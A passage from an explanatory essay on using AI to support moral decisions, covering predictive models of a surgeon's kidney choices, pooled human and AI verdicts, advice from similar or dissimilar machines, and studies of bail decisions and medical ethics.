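5. correct the model for ignorance, confusion and bias, for example by measuring how people's choices change when they get more information.

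In Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Can Artificial Intelligence Help Us Be More Moral?*, Sinnott-Armstrong says the corrections should cover only what people themselves regard as mistakes. If the model's judgement matches that of the surgeon at 3 a.m., the surgeon can be more confident. If it differs, the surgeon has a reason to think again or, if there is time, consult the hospital's ethics committee.

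How useful a warning is depends on how accurately the model predicts the surgeon's considered judgement. Suppose she departs from that judgement in 10 of 100 choices between two patients, and the model predicts it correctly 80% of the time, whether or not she has departed from it.

| | Model disagrees with her | Model agrees with her |
|---|---|---|
| She has lapsed (10 choices) | 8 | 2 |
| She hasn't lapsed (90 choices) | 18 | 72 |

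The model catches 8 of the 10 lapses, but 18 of its 26 warnings are false alarms. Its agreement is more informative, because in 72 of the 74 cases where it agrees with her (97%), she has judged as she would on reflection. A false alarm does little harm if she has an hour to reconsider, but much more if the kidney is deteriorating.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg acknowledge that they hadn't tested every step. Later studies, by a team that included Sinnott-Armstrong, Jana Schaich Borg and Vincent Conitzer, suggest that some people's choices are hard to predict. Keswani and colleagues studied repeated kidney choices and found that simple models had error rates 5% to 16% higher for people whose answers and priorities changed a lot between sessions than for people who were stable. Predictions for the unstable group also got worse over time. The team also interviewed 20 people and found that 10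 used cut-offs or similar rules, such as counting a fact only beyond a certain level. A model that adds up a fixed weight for each fact would not capture such rules. Thirteen of those interviewed thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, but 17 wanted it used cautiously and with a lot of human oversight.

#### One decision under two designs

Suppose the surgeon has to choose between Anna and Boris. Anna is 38, has two children and has waited two years. Boris is 55, has no children and has waited seven years. The surgeon leans towards Anna, whom she saw last week and likes.

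She enters the facts about both patients into a model of her own judgements. In her earlier choices she usually put a long wait ahead of having children, so the model predicts that she would choose Boris. She asks herself why she picked Anna, realises that she was thinking of last week's conversation, and switches to Boris. If she had instead remembered that Boris had a fever yesterday, which the model did not include, she would have had a good reason to overrule it.

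After she writes down "Anna", an AI that supplies facts searches both patients' records instead of giving her a prediction. It reports that very few donated kidneys are compatible with Boris, so he may wait years for another. The predictive model could not have alerted her to this if compatibility wasn't on its list of facts. But the facts the AI reports don't show her that she is favouring a patient she likes, and she might read them and still find a reason to choose Anna.

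Neither design would help much if she has always cared too little about older patients. The model would have learned the same habit from her choices, and knowing more about Boris wouldn't tell her how much his life should count. An AI that argued his side might at least make her defend her view.

### Pooling several verdicts

In a pool, people and models judge separately and a rule combines their answers, so nobody has to decide whether to accept advice. The medical study by Zöller and colleagues used this method. Pooling corrects errors that only a minority of the judges make.

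Adding models helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose a person who is right in 70% of yes-or-no cases votes with two models that are each right in 80%. If all three err independently, the majority is right in 86% of cases. If the two models always give the same answer, they outvote the person whenever she disagrees, and the majority is right in 80% of cases, the same as one model alone.

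Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, found that LLMs' errors were correlated, so averaging their predictions would remove only some of the errors. They had 555 Americans rate how appropriate various behaviours are in different places, such as laughing at a job interview, and asked LLMs to predict the average rating in each of 555 scenarios. GPT-4.5 came closer to the averages than any participant did, and three later models came closer than 96% to 99% of participants.

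The comparison favoured the models because accuracy was measured against the average opinion. The models predicted that average, while participants gave their own views, so anyone with an unusual opinion counted as inaccurate. The models could also make odd mistakes. GPT-4.5 predicted that people would rate reading in church 2.7 out of 9, but they rated it 6.4, perhaps because they thought of prayer books. Most people could have corrected that mistake, but the researchers didn't test people and models together.

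*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020) is a precedent for pooling people's moral judgements. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them trade donors. The project used people's choices between patients to guide the matching algorithm. The algorithm then reflects people's preferences, which is an improvement only if their shared preferences are sound.

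### Drafting common ground for a group

An AI can also help a group agree on a statement. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked members of small groups to write their opinions on a political question. An AI drafted possible group statements, predicted how each member would rank them, and put forward the one with the best overall support. It then revised the statement after the members criticised it. People tended to prefer the AI's statements to those written by human mediators, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

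This could correct mistakes people make about one another, such as a hospital committee's belief that its members disagree more than they do. But the experiment measured success by whether participants endorsed the statement, so it can't show that they judged the question better. If everyone on the committee undervalues older patients, a statement that reflects this bias will win their support.

### Advisers who resemble the person

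An adviser can correct a person only when it disagrees with her, so it must differ from her in some way. But people may pay less attention to advisers who differ from them. Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022) tested this conflict in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*.

The researchers first had 305 people make three kinds of yes-or-no prediction: whether someone in a photograph was over 21, whether a defendant would reoffend, and whether a speed dater wanted to see their date again. They scored the predictions against what was actually true. They then used what they knew about which questions people found hard to build decision aids that were equally accurate but made different mistakes. Some aids were wrong where people were usually wrong, some where people were usually right, and some at random.

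Another 596 people answered questions, saw an aid's answer and then answered again. They learned the correct answers to the first 25 questions, so they could see what kinds of mistakes the aid made. The table shows the results per 100 decisions.

| | Aid with human-like errors | Aid with opposite errors |
|---|---|---|
| Aid disagreed with the person's first answer | 26 | 57 |
| Person then switched | 11 | 15 |
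| Share of disagreements that led to a switch | 43% | 26% |

People also thought the human-like aids were more accurate, though they weren't. Even so, the aids with opposite errors changed more decisions because they disagreed with people more often. They also improved people's accuracy slightly more, though this difference was only just statistically significant.

The researchers' statistical model implies that people accepted 47% of correct opposing advice from the human-like aids and 34% of wrong opposing advice. For the aids with opposite errors, the figures were 36% and 12%. People were therefore better at telling good advice from bad when the aid didn't resemble them. This is probably because it made its mistakes on questions most people find easy, so they could see it was wrong.

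The two kinds of aid disagreed with people about different questions, so the gap between 43% and 26% may partly reflect the questions rather than the resemblance. Narayanan and colleagues' experiment on shared values has the same problem. Also, none of the three tasks involved moral judgement. People trust an aid less when they learn that it misjudged someone's age, but they seldom learn whether moral advice was right.

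The conflict may be less severe for moral advice, because an adviser can share a person's values without sharing her mistakes. The surgeon's model reflects her priorities and differs from her mainly when she is tired or biased, so she has good reason to listen to it. But it can't help when her values are wrong, and then she may need an adviser whose priorities she dislikes.

### Tests of the person, the AI and the pair

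*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the fullest comparison on a decision with moral stakes. In Dane County, Wisconsin, judges decide whether to release arrested people or demand cash bail. In about half of 1,891 hearings, chosen at random, the judge saw a computer's risk scores and recommendation. The researchers counted a decision as correct if it matched whether the person would miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime if released without bail.

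Nobody can observe what a person required to post cash bail would have done without that requirement. But random assignment made the two sets of hearings alike, so the researchers could compare the judge's error rates with and without the recommendation. They found no significant difference. The recommendation had only a small influence on the judge's decisions, which matched it in 70% of hearings when the judge hadn't seen it and 76% when the judge had.

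The researchers could calculate only a range of possible error rates for the algorithm alone, but this was enough to show that it did worse than the judge at predicting missed court dates and violent crimes. It set bail too often for people who would have caused no trouble. An LLM deciding alone also did worse than the judge. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviews the wider research and concludes that such tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

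The bail study tests only predictions, but a judge also has to decide how many harmless people it is acceptable to burden with bail to prevent one violent crime. That is a moral question, and we can't settle it by looking at how people behave after release.

Studies closer to moral verdicts don't test people and AI judging together. In clinical ethics, *Performance of GPT-4o and Claude in Medical Ethics Scenarios* (Desai, Gorsky and Zelenski, 2026) compared the two models with medical students and orthopaedic residents on 200 exam questions. *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics* (Mugu, Carr and colleagues, 2025) examined agreement between people and models on cases about patient autonomy, and *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* (Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026) examined how recommendations vary between models. Research ethics has a prototype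 assistant, *EthicAlly* (2025), but apparently no test comparing people alone, AI alone and the two together.

| Study | Task | Standard of correctness | Who was scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben-Michael and colleagues | Bail decisions | Behaviour if released without bail | Judge, algorithm, judge with algorithm |
| Park and colleagues | Offensive comments | Native speakers' labels | AI, AI with people; people alone on a few comments |
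| Strimling and colleagues | Social norms | Average rating | People, AI |
| Desai and colleagues | Clinical ethics questions | Question banks' answers | People, AI |
| Meincke and colleagues | Everyday dilemmas | Readers' view of which advice is more useful | Columnist, AI |

Xu and colleagues scored people, GPT-5-mini and the two combined on a wide range of tasks. People's majority answers were right 49.9% of the time, far less often than GPT-5-mini's, and the small gain from combining the two could be due to chance. The tasks covered knowledge, factual accuracy, reasoning about long texts and detecting deception, none of which requires a moral judgement. Some questions came from BIG-Bench, a broad collection that may include a few moral ones, but the researchers give a single result for all of them.

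They also tried two ways of helping people with the questions on which the AI was least confident. In one, people saw the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's own 37.7%. They improved by 17 percentage points on questions the AI had got right, but by only 5 on those it had got wrong, a gain that could be due to chance. The explained answers mostly led people to adopt the AI's correct answers and did little to help them catch its mistakes.

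In the other, the AI split each question into parts and asked people about the parts it was unsure of. This helped with long texts but failed completely on the few deception questions. Given a conversation about gardening in which an AI might be deceiving someone, the model produced sub-questions about gardening and none about deception. A chatbot that split up the question about the affair in the same way might ask the woman when and how to tell her friend, but never whether she should tell her at all.
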